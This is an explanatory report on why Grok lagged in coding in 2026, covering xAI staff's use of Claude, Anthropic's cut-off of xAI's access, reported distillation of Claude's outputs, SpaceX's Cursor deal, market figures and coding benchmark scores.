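# Grok's lag in coding and its reluctant use inside SpaceX and xAI

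## What are Grok, xAI and Cursor, and why does coding matter to them?

Grok is a family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes Grok. It became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, in February 2026. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that some SpaceX engineers were slow to adopt Grok, and that some xAI staff wrote their code with Claude, a model from xAI's competitor Anthropic. Musk had said a month earlier that Grok was behind in coding. The day before Bloomberg's story, SpaceX announced an option to buy Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, for $60 billion.

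Businesses now spend more on AI that writes software than on any other AI application, so a weakness in coding is a serious commercial problem, even though most people who use chatbots never write code.

### From completing a line to finishing a task

The first widely used AI coding tools, such as GitHub Copilot (2021), worked much like word suggestions on a phone. A programmer began a line, the tool suggested the rest, and the programmer accepted it or typed over it. Chatbots later let people ask for a whole function in plain English and paste the answer into their project.

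A coding agent carries out a whole task that the programmer describes, such as fixing a fault that logs users out. It searches the project's files, edits the ones that seem relevant, runs the project's tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass or it gives up. The programmer can do something else in the meantime. Gartner's *Leading in Enterprise AI Coding Agents Requires More Than Product Momentum* describes a market that moved rapidly from completion to agents, where vendors compete on how well their products coordinate long jobs as well as on code quality.

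Someone who works this way chooses a model, a harness and an editor, which are easy to confuse. The model, such as Grok or Claude, is the trained network that produces text and code. It cannot open a file by itself. The harness is the software around the model that supplies files, tools and instructions, runs the commands the model writes, and returns the results. Anthropic's Claude Code is a harness for Claude, and OpenAI's Codex is one for OpenAI's models. The editor is the program in which a person reads and changes code. Cursor, made by the company Anysphere, is an editor with a built-in harness. Its users can choose models from several companies, including Anysphere's own coding model, Composer.

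An engineer who works in Cursor may be running Claude, so a team's use of Cursor does not show whether Grok or another model writes its code. The same model can also do well in one tool and badly in another, because a harness that finds the right files and returns full error messages leaves the model less to guess.

AI companies measure use in tokens, units of text roughly the length of a short word. They charge either a subscription fee or a price per million tokens that the model reads and writes. Software companies usually buy tokens through an API, a connection that lets one company's program send requests to another company's model. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese news report on business spending, gives an average price of about $0.70 per million tokens for closed models. At that price, a question and answer totaling a thousand tokens costs less than a tenth of a cent,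 while an agent that uses ten million tokens costs $7.

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns by predicting what comes next in a very large body of text and code. In post-training, developers train it further for particular kinds of work. For coding, they can have the model attempt programming tasks and reward the attempts that pass the tests. Developers can also use a shortcut called distillation, training one model on another's outputs to give it some of the other model's ability.

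### The company behind Grok

xAI released Grok-1 in November 2023 and had reached Grok-4.3 by April 2026. Those dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that SpaceX filed with the US securities regulator before it sold shares to the public. The prospectus also dates the two mergers that brought Grok into SpaceX. On March 28, 2025 xAI acquired the owner of X, the social network that Musk had bought in October 2022, when it was still Twitter. On February 2, 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, in a deal that valued the combined company at about $1.25 trillion.

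Because Musk controlled SpaceX, xAI and X, SpaceX recast its earlier accounts as though it had already owned the other two. It reports xAI and X together as its "AI segment", which includes X's advertising income, so it is hard to tell what Grok earns.

SpaceX's shares began trading on June 12, 2026, after an offering at $135 a share. The AI business was called xAI until the merger, when it became SpaceX's AI unit. It was then renamed SpaceXAI, and on October 4, 2026, Musk posted that it would become SpaceXSI. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that President Trump wants people to use instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). Most of the people who founded xAI with Musk have left.

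The unit also owns data centers on a scale that few companies can match. SpaceX put the capacity of its two sites, Colossus and Colossus II, at about one gigawatt at the end of March 2026. It also rents computing power to outside customers, including Anthropic. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* argues that this arrangement counts against the idea that Grok is what protects the business from competitors, because a direct competitor is paying to use the machines and doesn't need the model.

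### Why coding brings in so much money

Coding matters partly because the work suits AI agents. *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (字母榜, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the contest between Codex and Claude Code, points out that programmers already sit at a computer with a clear task, existing code and a set of tests. It is easier to tell whether an agent has finished a programming job than whether it has, say, written a good strategy memo. Once the tools were good enough, programmers adopted them quickly and formed habits around them.

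The other part is billing, because an agent keeps using tokens after its user has left the desk, while a person asking a chatbot questions can only read so fast. 岳 reported that agents account for 80% of all tokens on OpenRouter, a service through which customers reach many different models. A customer's bill then depends much more on how much work the agents do than on how many employees have an account. Campus Technology's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth* (2026) describes the same change, with spending rising much faster than the number of paying organizations as money moves from access for staff to work by agents.

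*2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, gives the fullest estimate of the market. It put business spending on using AI at $177 billion a year, more than four times the total a year before. Applications account for $77.3 billion of that, including $34.0 billion for coding, which has grown 7.7-fold in a year, according to Menlo figures reported by Rojas (2026) in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*. Claude Code and Codex together take $24.0 billion of the coding total, up from about $1 billion. Independent companies, led by Cursor, take $10.1 billion, 2.9 times their total a year earlier.

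Dividing those totals by their growth rates suggests that in 2025 the independents had roughly $3.5 billion of a $4.4 billion market, or nearly four fifths. Their sales have almost tripled since then, but their share has fallen to 30% because the companies that make the models took most of the new money, which is uncomfortable for Cursor. Anthropic both supplies Cursor with Claude and competes with it through Claude Code.

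Menlo, an investor in Anthropic, based these estimates on a survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers and its own analysis of the market. Gartner estimated a much smaller market for enterprise coding agents, between $9.8 billion and $11.0 billion a year as of April 2026. Fast growth between April and September explains some of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. 字母榜 reported that Claude Code alone passed $10 billion a year by the end of April, which would leave almost nothing for other companies in Gartner's total. The two firms are evidently counting different things. It seems safe to conclude that coding is a market of tens of billions of dollars by late 2026, but each company's exact share is uncertain.

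The evidence for single products is thinner. The usual measure is annualized revenue, meaning a recent month or so of sales scaled up to a full year. For Claude Code, 字母榜 reports about $2.5 billion in February 2026, more than $6 billion at the end of March and more than $14 billion in June. Growth then slowed. The tracking firm TickerTrends estimated $15.1 billion on August 10, but that figure did not come from Anthropic. The best public number for Codex is its user count, which OpenAI's head of the product confirmed was 20 million a week in August. If Claude Code was still earning about $15 billion when Menlo made its estimate, Codex would account for roughly $9 billion of the joint total, though this mixes two sources that may define revenue differently. Cursor's revenue is part of the independents' $10.1 billion, which also includes revenue from Cognition, Factory and app builders such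 as Lovable.

Coding is the largest business application of AI. a16z's *where enterprises are actually adopting ai*, from another venture firm, puts it ahead of other uses by nearly a factor of ten. But Claude Code does not make up most of Anthropic's revenue. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, cite a report that Anthropic's annualized revenue reached $65 billion by the end of July, which would make Claude Code between a fifth and a quarter of it. Coding's total share of Anthropic's revenue is higher, because customers such as Cursor also buy Claude's tokens through the API to write code, and those sales are not counted under Claude Code. It is hard to tell from outside how much higher.

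A company with a strong coding product can grow quickly. Anthropic's prospectus shows revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026), up from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 (Rijo, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, 2026).

### What xAI earned in 2025

SpaceX's prospectus was the first detailed public account of xAI's finances. The figures below are SpaceX's own and cover its whole AI segment, which includes X as well as Grok.

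| AI segment, $ million | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2,620 | 3,201 | 818 |
| Research and development | 1,176 | 5,064 | 2,379 |
| Operating loss | 1,561 | 6,355 | 2,469 |
| Capital expenditure | 5,633 | 12,727 | 7,723 |

The segment's revenue grew by 22% in 2025, while its spending on research and development, mostly for training Grok and the machines used to do so, more than quadrupled and exceeded revenue. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) observed that the segment's revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026 was about a third less than Twitter alone had once generated in a quarter.

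According to the prospectus, the segment's revenue from "AI solutions and infrastructure" rose by $465 million between 2024 and 2025. A press account, *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026), mistakenly gave that increase as the total. The total was larger. Morningstar calculated that the segment without X's advertising brought in 6.7% of SpaceX's $18.7 billion revenue, or about $1.25 billion.

Even this overstates what Grok earned, since it includes subscriptions to X and fees for the use of X's data. At the end of 2025, the segment had about 4.9 million paying subscribers, but only about 0.9 million paid for one of Grok's own plans. The rest subscribed to X. By the end of March 2026, the number on Grok's plans had roughly doubled to 1.9 million.

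Of the $465 million increase, subscriptions to X and Grok account for $365 million and data licensing for $88 million. The remaining $12 million or so covers everything else under the heading, including API access to Grok, which is what a maker of coding tools would buy. In the first quarter of 2026, the same subtraction leaves about $2 million. Some business customers may pay for Grok by subscription and so be counted under subscriptions, but these figures show no sign of the metered, agent-driven sales that were raising Anthropic's revenue. Claude Code's annualized revenue in February 2026, before most of its growth, was about twice what xAI and X together had earned outside advertising in 2025.

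SpaceX told prospective shareholders that it saw "substantial opportunities" to win business and government customers. It planned to do so partly through a partnership with Cursor to improve Grok and possibly develop coding models that the two companies would own jointly. SpaceX's data centers would provide the computing power for the training.

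## What did Bloomberg report in April 2026, and how strong is the evidence?

On April 21, 2026, SpaceX announced that it had an option to buy Cursor. That evening, Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) described the deal as part of an effort to catch up with competitors in AI coding tools. Less than a day later, Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that some of Musk's employees were reluctant to use Grok.

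Bloomberg reported that some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work because it was "not as effective as rival tools." It also reported that "certain staffers" within xAI, by then a division of SpaceX, had been using tools such as Claude for coding instead of Grok.

The wording is careful. "Technical work" covers more than coding, and at a rocket company it could include calculations or analyzing test results. "Slow to adopt" doesn't rule out that some engineers had already adopted Grok or that others would later. The claim about xAI is narrower because it concerns only coding, but it is more striking because these people worked for the company that made Grok.

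Bloomberg attributed the claim about SpaceX engineers to anonymous "people familiar with the matter" and the claim about xAI to "some of the people," so the xAI claim, the more striking of the two, had fewer sources. The opening paragraphs, where both claims appear, omit the number of sources, their jobs, and the number of employees who preferred other tools.

FX Leaders' *Elon Musk Places $60 Billion Bet on AI Coding Startup Cursor* is a longer retelling that follows Bloomberg's opening almost sentence by sentence without crediting it. The rest probably comes from the same Bloomberg article. The retelling also contains no counts and no reply from SpaceX or xAI.

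### The sales campaign

Bloomberg reported that Musk's staff were reluctant to use Grok even though xAI had spent months trying to persuade businesses to use it to speed up their coding. FX Leaders adds that staff were under pressure to show, before SpaceX went public, that they could raise revenue substantially. Until mid-2025, most of that revenue had come from Musk's other ventures. xAI was also pitching Grok to large Wall Street firms and US government agencies, apparently for internal business tasks and performance reviews.

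The campaign won some customers, but in May, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Races to Get Wall Street Firms to Use Grok Chatbot* (2026) described them as having ties to Musk's business empire. It named Apollo Global Management, Morgan Stanley and Valor Equity Partners as users. Apollo and Morgan Stanley also used other companies' models. Financiers rarely used Grok, even at banks that had signed up.

Reuters' *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) called Grok a flop with federal agencies. Reuters interviewed seven federal employees and three contracting experts and reviewed the agencies' own inventories of the AI they used. This evidence is stronger than what Bloomberg offered in April because other people can check the inventories.

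Neither story is specifically about coding, and an agency or a bank can reject a chatbot for reasons unrelated to coding. But both stories make it harder to attribute the April report to the preferences of a few engineers. So does SpaceX's prospectus, which shows no sign of large metered sales to businesses.

### How much corroboration there is

Other newsrooms had already reported parts of the xAI story. In March, Futurism's *Back to One* relayed a Financial Times account that xAI staff blamed Grok's training data for leaving it far behind Claude Code and Codex. The Decoder, summarizing reporting by The Information, wrote that xAI engineers kept using Claude through personal accounts and an intermediary after Anthropic cut off their official access in January.

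These accounts may not be fully independent. xAI was losing staff that spring, and the same unhappy or departing employees could have spoken to all three newsrooms. Musk's public statement in March that Grok was behind in coding doesn't depend on those employees, and it went against his commercial interests, with a share sale three months away.

So we can safely accept that some people at xAI were writing code with Claude. The evidence about SpaceX engineers is weaker, because it comes only from Bloomberg's anonymous sources. The claim is plausible, but SpaceX had acquired xAI only eleven weeks before the story, and large engineering organizations seldom change their tools that quickly. Musk's other ventures had been paying xAI before the merger, so Grok may not have been new to these engineers. Bloomberg's opening doesn't make clear how long they had been able to use it, or whether anyone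 had told them to switch.

SpaceX does not seem to have contested the report. Gizmodo asked SpaceX for comment for *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, an August article that repeated the claim about xAI, but had received no reply by publication. That silence is only weak evidence for the report, particularly since SpaceX may simply not answer such requests.

### How later accounts hardened the claim

Gizmodo credited Bloomberg with finding in April that "not even xAI staffers who liked to vibe code used" Grok, and added that these employees "frequently" used Claude. ("Vibe coding" means describing a program to an AI model and accepting what it writes with little checking.) Gizmodo's article was about a meeting at which Musk reportedly told Cursor's staff that his AI company had fallen behind.

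Bloomberg's opening supports neither statement. They turn "certain staffers" into all the xAI staff who code this way, and using Claude instead of Grok for some work into not using Grok at all. The opening said Musk's employees had "sometimes" been reluctant, and gave no other indication of frequency. Gizmodo then called the stronger version perhaps the clearest internal evidence that something was deeply wrong with Grok. Someone who read the story there would reasonably think Bloomberg had found that staff generally refused to use Grok.

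Less obvious changes to Bloomberg's wording had appeared much earlier. FX Leaders kept "some" in the body of its article but dropped it from the summary at the top, which described "SpaceX engineers" in general as reluctant. It also changed Bloomberg's "effective" to "efficient," and its summary blamed Grok's "inefficiency." A coding tool is effective if it gets the job done and efficient if it does so with few resources, so Grok may well have been less effective but more efficient.

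Reports about Musk's companies tend to get rewritten this way. In October 2026 he wrote that SpaceX "will use" whichever model suits each job best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 among them, and some outlets reported that SpaceX was already doing so. The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Bot and Claude* (2026) compared 13 headlines on that story with the underlying text and rated seven as supported, five as stretched and one as unsupported. The site is machine-run, so its ratings deserve some caution, but readers can easily check that some outlets changed "will" to "now".

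The exact wording matters because one version is much stronger evidence than the other. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers, and 1% of them would prefer a competitor's tool even if their own company's were just as good. A reporter could then truthfully write that "certain staffers" used the competitor's tool, because ten of them would. That report would be true whether the company's own product was excellent or poor, so it barely helps to tell which. But if none of xAI's programmers used Grok, personal taste could hardly explain it.

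### Does staff preference show that Grok was worse?

The tools xAI's own engineers choose are worth attention because they had several reasons to prefer Grok. They could presumably use it for free, and they could report faults directly to the people able to fix them. They were also better placed than most customers to know how to get good results from it. Many would have benefited from Grok's success, in reputation and perhaps in the value of their shares. A small disadvantage in quality therefore shouldn't have been enough to make them switch to Claude.

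Bloomberg's sources attributed the slow adoption at SpaceX to Grok being less effective. That explanation is more informative than the slow adoption alone, provided the sources knew why their colleagues had made the choice.

Habit is another possible explanation. A programmer who has used Claude Code for months has written instructions for it, learned which tasks it handles badly and fitted it into a daily routine. Switching tools means repeating much of that work, so an engineer might put it off even if Grok were slightly better. Habit could explain a good part of the delay at SpaceX. It explains less of the delay at xAI, where engineers had Grok from the start, though those who joined from other companies would have brought their habits with them.

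It is also hard to tell whether the engineers were rejecting Grok or the software around it, known as a harness. Bloomberg's sources compared Grok with rival "tools," and a tool such as Claude Code combines a model with a harness. The Decoder, in its report on the Cursor deal, put xAI behind Codex and Claude Code on tooling as well as coding performance. Semafor expected xAI to develop Cursor into a full harness, which would make little sense if xAI already had a competitive one. If an engineer gave up on Grok because it kept losing track of the project's files, the fault may have been in the harness.

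It is unclear how much a harness can contribute. In *Elon's Secret Weapon*, limitlessfm argued that Cursor's real advantage was its harness, and cited a University of Chicago study in which teams using Cursor merged 39% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). The newsletter attributed the gain to the harness because Cursor merely wraps Claude. But teams that adopt Cursor get a model and a harness together, so the 39% could come from either. Measuring the harness's effect alone would require keeping the model fixed and changing the software around it.

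Semafor also wrote that Grok's models had historically done worse than others on coding tasks, so the harness probably wasn't the whole problem. The engineers' choice alone can't show how much of the gap came from the models and how much from the harness.

The preferences of xAI's staff are a poor guide to whether Grok could sell, because customers have to consider price. An engineer whose employer pays for every tool has no reason to save money and will pick the best one, which if anything strengthens the inference about Grok's quality. In July, Electrek reported on a leaderboard where a later model, Grok 4.5, had the lowest coding score of the models shown and also the lowest cost per task. A business with thousands of routine jobs might sensibly choose such a model even though its maker's engineers would not. Semafor saw this kind of opening for Grok because Claude Code was becoming more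 expensive.

Some of the Claude use at xAI may not reflect engineers' preferences. According to The Decoder, xAI trained its own coding models on Claude's outputs for months. A count of Claude users would include engineers collecting those outputs as well as those who wanted help with their code. Still, xAI probably would not have trained on Claude's outputs unless it thought Claude's code was better than Grok's.

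Finally, AI companies often rely on one another's technology. Cursor sells access to its competitors' models, and its own model turned out to be a modified version of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, as The Decoder noted. Cursor made that decision as a company, which differs from engineers choosing their own tools, but it shows that a firm can build a successful coding product on an outside model. If engineers at other AI developers also regularly use competitors' coding tools, then the use of Claude at xAI was ordinary, and only unusually heavy use would count against Grok.

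The April report is decent evidence that Grok was the weaker coding tool, mostly because Musk and the Financial Times' sources had already described the same weakness. It can't show how large the gap was. The evidence from xAI's staff is stronger than the evidence from SpaceX's engineers, because habit could largely explain why the engineers were slow to adopt Grok.

### What data would settle the question

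The most useful figure would be each employee's monthly token use, broken down by model and type of work. It would show whether "certain staffers" meant a dozen people or most of the programmers, and whether they used Claude for everything or only for difficult jobs. SpaceX should already have much of this information in its suppliers' bills, except for any use through personal accounts.

Token counts could make a bad model look popular, because an agent that fails and tries again uses more tokens than one that succeeds the first time. It would help to know how many finished code changes came from each model and how many passed review. The company's rules on which models employees could use would also matter, because heavy use of Grok would be weak evidence that engineers preferred it if managers had blocked everything else.

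Cursor offers a way to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor around August 15, according to Gizmodo, and engineers can switch between models in the editor while keeping the same files, tools and instructions. If SpaceX let its engineers choose freely and published how often they picked Grok or Claude for similar tasks, outsiders would have much better evidence than anonymous sources can provide.

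## Why did xAI's engineers code with Claude, and what happened when they were cut off?

xAI's use of Claude became public more than three months before Bloomberg's story. Early in January 2026, apparently on Wednesday the 7th, xAI co-founder Tony Wu wrote to staff that many of them had probably noticed Anthropic's models no longer responding in Cursor. Kylie Robison of the publication Core Memory was the first to report the message, according to VentureBeat. Wu passed on Cursor's explanation, which was that Anthropic was enforcing "a new policy" against "all its major competitors."

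Wu called this "both bad and good news." He wrote that xAI would "get a hit on productivity," but that the loss "rly pushes us to develop our own coding product / models," as quoted in Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding*. Nikita Bier, who ran product at X, posted that it was "time to ban Anthropic from X," Storyboard18 reported.

Wu's message is better evidence that xAI's staff coded with Claude than anything in Bloomberg's opening, because it came from a co-founder writing to colleagues who would have known if he was wrong. He also wrote "many of you," where Bloomberg had "certain staffers," though it isn't clear whether he was addressing the whole company or one group of engineers. In the passages that reporters quoted, Wu didn't reproach anyone and treated Claude as a normal tool that staff had lost, which suggests that xAI's managers knew about this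 and accepted it.

### Why an AI company would use a competitor's model

Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, asked why a leading AI lab would want to depend on a competitor for its daily work. Much of that work is ordinary software engineering. Training Grok requires programs that collect and clean the data, spread the training over thousands of chips and restart it when a chip fails. Engineers who use their own company's weaker model for this work run into its faults every day and can fix them sooner, but everything else goes more slowly, including work on the next model. If they use Claude, they get more done but learn less about Grok. Wu's bad news and good news were the two sides of this trade-off.

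Claude had also just improved. On January 4, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, described Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as an "inflection point" at which "a whole bunch of much harder coding problems open up." That is one programmer's impression, but Musk had also called Opus 4.5 "outstanding" in a post on December 10, four weeks before Wu's message. LatestLY's *‘Claude Opus 4.5 Is Outstanding’* (2025) reported that he praised Anthropic's pretraining in particular.

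Musk added that Grok was still better at logic that wasn't in Claude's pretraining data, and that Tesla's chip designers preferred Grok even after he had asked them to try Opus. Employees have an obvious reason to tell Musk they prefer his AI, so this deserves some skepticism, but it may still be true. Chip design relies on private specifications that are unlikely to be in an outside model's training data, whereas much of the code engineers write at an AI company resembles code that is widely available online. Musk was openly encouraging staff at one of his companies to test Claude, so engineers at xAI had little reason to think he would object to their using it.

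Wu mentioned losing only Anthropic's models. If xAI's engineers could still choose GPT-5.2 in Cursor, the drop in productivity Wu expected would have come from switching to the best model they had left, which might not have been Grok. Some of that drop would have been temporary, while they got used to a different model.

### What Anthropic's terms forbid

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" without Anthropic's express approval, and from helping anyone else do so. Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes that a customer, or any of that customer's users, is breaking this rule.

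The rule covers users, so Anthropic could act against xAI even inside another company's editor. When Cursor sells access to Claude, Cursor is Anthropic's customer and the engineer is Cursor's user. Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to give written notice of a suspension, but only to the customer. If xAI's engineers reached Claude through Cursor's account, they could easily have learned of the suspension as Wu described, when the models stopped responding.

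The ban covers much more than copying Claude. If an xAI engineer asks Claude to fix a bug in the program that manages Grok's training, none of Claude's text ends up in Grok's training data, but the engineer is plausibly using Claude to build a competing product. Asking for help with a payroll script is much harder to call competition. Anthropic would struggle to sort such requests one by one, so blocking the whole company is simpler.

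Anthropic assigns its rights in Claude's outputs, including code, to customers who comply with its terms. A bank can keep the payment software that Claude wrote for it, but it can't use Claude to train a competing model.

The rule predates January. Anthropic's March 2024 terms for customers who used Claude through Google's cloud contained almost the same restriction (Anthropic, 2024). The "new policy" that Wu heard about from Cursor was probably a decision to enforce an old rule there.

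### Windsurf and OpenAI

Anthropic had restricted two other companies' access to its models in 2025. In June, with less than a week's notice, it cut nearly all the Claude 3.x capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, a code editor that competes with Cursor. In Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Windsurf's team wrote that it had been willing to pay for the capacity and had to remove direct access for free users. By July 16, all Windsurf's paying users had direct access to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.

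Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude after news leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also cited limited computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Anthropic didn't attribute the restriction to a breach of its terms.

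OpenAI lost access two months later, and this time Anthropic alleged a breach. The American Bazaar reported that OpenAI had connected its internal tools to Claude to compare it with OpenAI's own models on coding, writing and safety. An Anthropic spokesperson said OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service" (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). OpenAI described its use as "industry standard." Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

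The spokesperson complained that OpenAI's staff had used Claude Code, but did not allege that OpenAI had trained on Claude's outputs. This suggests that Anthropic reads its terms broadly. On that reading, xAI's engineers breached the terms as soon as they used Claude to help build Grok.

Anthropic has not cut off every competitor. It kept supplying Cursor even though Cursor sells its own coding model, Composer. In August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI stopped supplying Cursor under a clause triggered by the change of owner, according to *OpenAI’s Cursor Termination Turns Model Supply Into a Competitive Weapon* (Park, 2026). Within hours, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said his company would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor, The State of AI reported. Cursor now belonged to SpaceX, Grok's maker, but Anthropic was also renting SpaceX's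 chips by then. Anthropic's terms let it refuse a competitor, and whether it does so seems to depend largely on its commercial interests at the time.

### Training on Claude's outputs

In June 2026, The Information, citing six people involved with the work, reported that xAI had long sought to use Anthropic's technology to develop its own products. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, xAI trained its coding models directly on Claude's outputs for months before the cut-off. Some use of Claude reportedly continued unofficially after January.

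This is distillation, and for coding it works roughly as follows. A developer has the stronger model attempt a large set of programming tasks. It records the answers and, for an agent, the steps, such as which files the agent opened, which commands it ran and how it responded to errors. The developer can throw out attempts that fail the tests. It then trains its own model to predict the remaining records word by word, much as in pretraining, until that model tends to approach similar tasks in the same way.

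Distillation is attractive to a company that has fallen behind. Rewarding a model for passing tests works only if it sometimes passes. On tasks it always fails, it can instead imitate a stronger model's solutions, which usually cost much less than paying a programmer to write them. But the weaker model mostly learns what the stronger one can already do, so distillation is better for catching up than for taking the lead. The developer also has to collect new examples whenever the stronger model improves.

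The story comes from six people with direct involvement, which makes the sourcing fairly strong. But all six are anonymous, and The Decoder was summarizing their account, not confirming it. The closest on-the-record confirmation is a statement Musk made in court about a different company's models.

### Musk's testimony

On April 30, 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. According to press accounts collected by TechRound, Musk answered that AI companies generally distill one another and that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its own models. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called this perhaps the biggest revelation of the trial up to then.

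Musk also defended using other companies' models to "validate" one's own as "standard practice," according to TechRound. But validating a model is different from training it. To validate Grok against ChatGPT, a company might give both the same thousand questions and compare the answers, which would leave Grok unchanged. Distillation trains Grok on ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's "industry standard" defense in 2025 was about comparing models in this way, so it isn't evidence that training on a competitor's outputs is standard.

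Musk may still be right that distillation is widespread. Semafor described it as common but "less and less accepted." Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Vs Musk* reported that Musk responded by accusing Anthropic of hypocrisy and data theft. If The Information's sources are right, his company had been training on Claude's outputs only weeks earlier.

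Musk's testimony makes the report about Claude more believable because it shows that xAI was willing to train on a competitor's outputs, but it doesn't confirm that xAI trained on Claude's. The defense that this practice is common may answer the charge that xAI behaved unusually badly, but it would not excuse a breach of Anthropic's terms.

### What each use implies about Grok

Accounts of the January cut-off often don't distinguish between writing code with Claude and training models on its outputs. VentureBeat said Anthropic was restricting the use of its models to train competing systems, but the parts of Wu's message it quoted were about engineers losing access to a tool. Gergely thought Anthropic had probably acted to prevent distillation. That is plausible, especially after the June report, but a policy aimed at all major competitors would have applied to xAI even if it had never distilled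 anything.

An engineer who writes code with Claude is choosing the tool that seems best for the job at the time. That choice counts against Grok as a coding tool, or against the software around it, but using Claude to write code doesn't give Grok Claude's abilities. Claude may help xAI build Grok faster, as a better laptop would.

Training on Claude's outputs, by contrast, would mean that some of Grok's coding ability came from Claude, so Grok's scores on coding tests would overstate how well xAI could build a coding model without help. The pace of improvement also might not last once xAI lost access to those outputs. The method evidently didn't close the gap, since Musk was still saying in March that Grok was behind. But distillation isn't proof of weakness, because a developer with a good coding model of its own might still use the method to save money.

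The two uses can also overlap, because a company can save the sessions in which its engineers code with Claude and later use them as training data.

Bloomberg's April report, published 15 weeks after the cut-off, cited sources who said that certain staff "have been using" Claude to write code. They could have meant before January, after it, or both. If they meant only the earlier period, the report adds little to Wu's message. If the use continued into the spring, it is stronger evidence against Grok. Engineers who pick Claude from a menu in their editor may prefer it only slightly. Those who kept using it after they lost official access, and after a co-founder told them to treat the loss as a push to build their own tools, presumably thought Claude was enough better to be worth the trouble, unless they were using it to collect training data.

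## How far behind was Grok in coding in early 2026?

In independent tests, Grok solved about half as many programming tasks as Claude in January 2026, and between 60% and 70% as many in the spring. Over roughly the same period, Grok went from the most-used family of models on the routing service OpenRouter to a minor one.

### The Grok models on offer

Only one of the Grok models then on sale, Grok Code Fast 1, was built for programming. xAI released it on August 28, 2025, and designed it to be fast and cheap. According to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1* (2025), the company's engineers were "heavy users of agentic coding tools" and found them frustratingly slow for everyday jobs. xAI trained the model from scratch on code-heavy text, then on programming tasks and real pull requests. xAI charged $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.50 per million written. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model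 in February 2026, cost $5 and $25.

xAI published a single test score for the model, 70.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real faults from open-source projects. It ran that test in its own harness, so the score is hard to compare with anyone else's. The Decoder reported that early users found the model fast but error-prone, and weak on complex tasks.

The others were general-purpose models that could also write code. Grok 4, from July 2025, was the full-size model, and Grok 4.1 Fast, from November, was a cheap one, at $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Grok 4.20 followed in March 2026 at $2 and $6. Its strength was factual reliability. When it didn't know an answer, it made one up only about one time in five, a record low at the time, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*. Grok 4.3, released at the end of April,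 was cheaper, at $1.25 and $2.50.

### Scores on two coding tests

Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of 89 tasks that a model must do through a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. One task is to train a program that classifies Yelp reviews. The finished file must be under 150 megabytes and reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on reviews the model has not seen. A model has a time limit for each task and gets credit only if its work passes every check. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gives results for dozens of models, all run in the same harness.

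Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, averages the results of its coding tests into the Coding Index, a single score out of 100. One of those tests is a harder selection of Terminal-Bench tasks, so the index and Terminal-Bench partly overlap. The Coding Index scores below come from a copy of the index in MEO Advisors' *AA Coding Index* (2026), dated June 7, except for Grok 4.20's, which comes from a copy in Design for Online's *Grok 4.20 0309 (Reasoning)* (2026), dated April 24. The Terminal-Bench scores are from June 4. The months in the table show roughly when each set of models was current.

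| Test and month (2026) | Grok | Claude | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, January | Grok 4: 28.1% | Opus 4.5: 58.4% | GPT-5.2: 51.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, March | Grok 4.20: 40.5% | Opus 4.6: 58.4% | GPT-5.3 Codex: 64.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, May | Grok 4.3: 43.5% | Opus 4.7: 68.5% | GPT-5.5: 73.2% |
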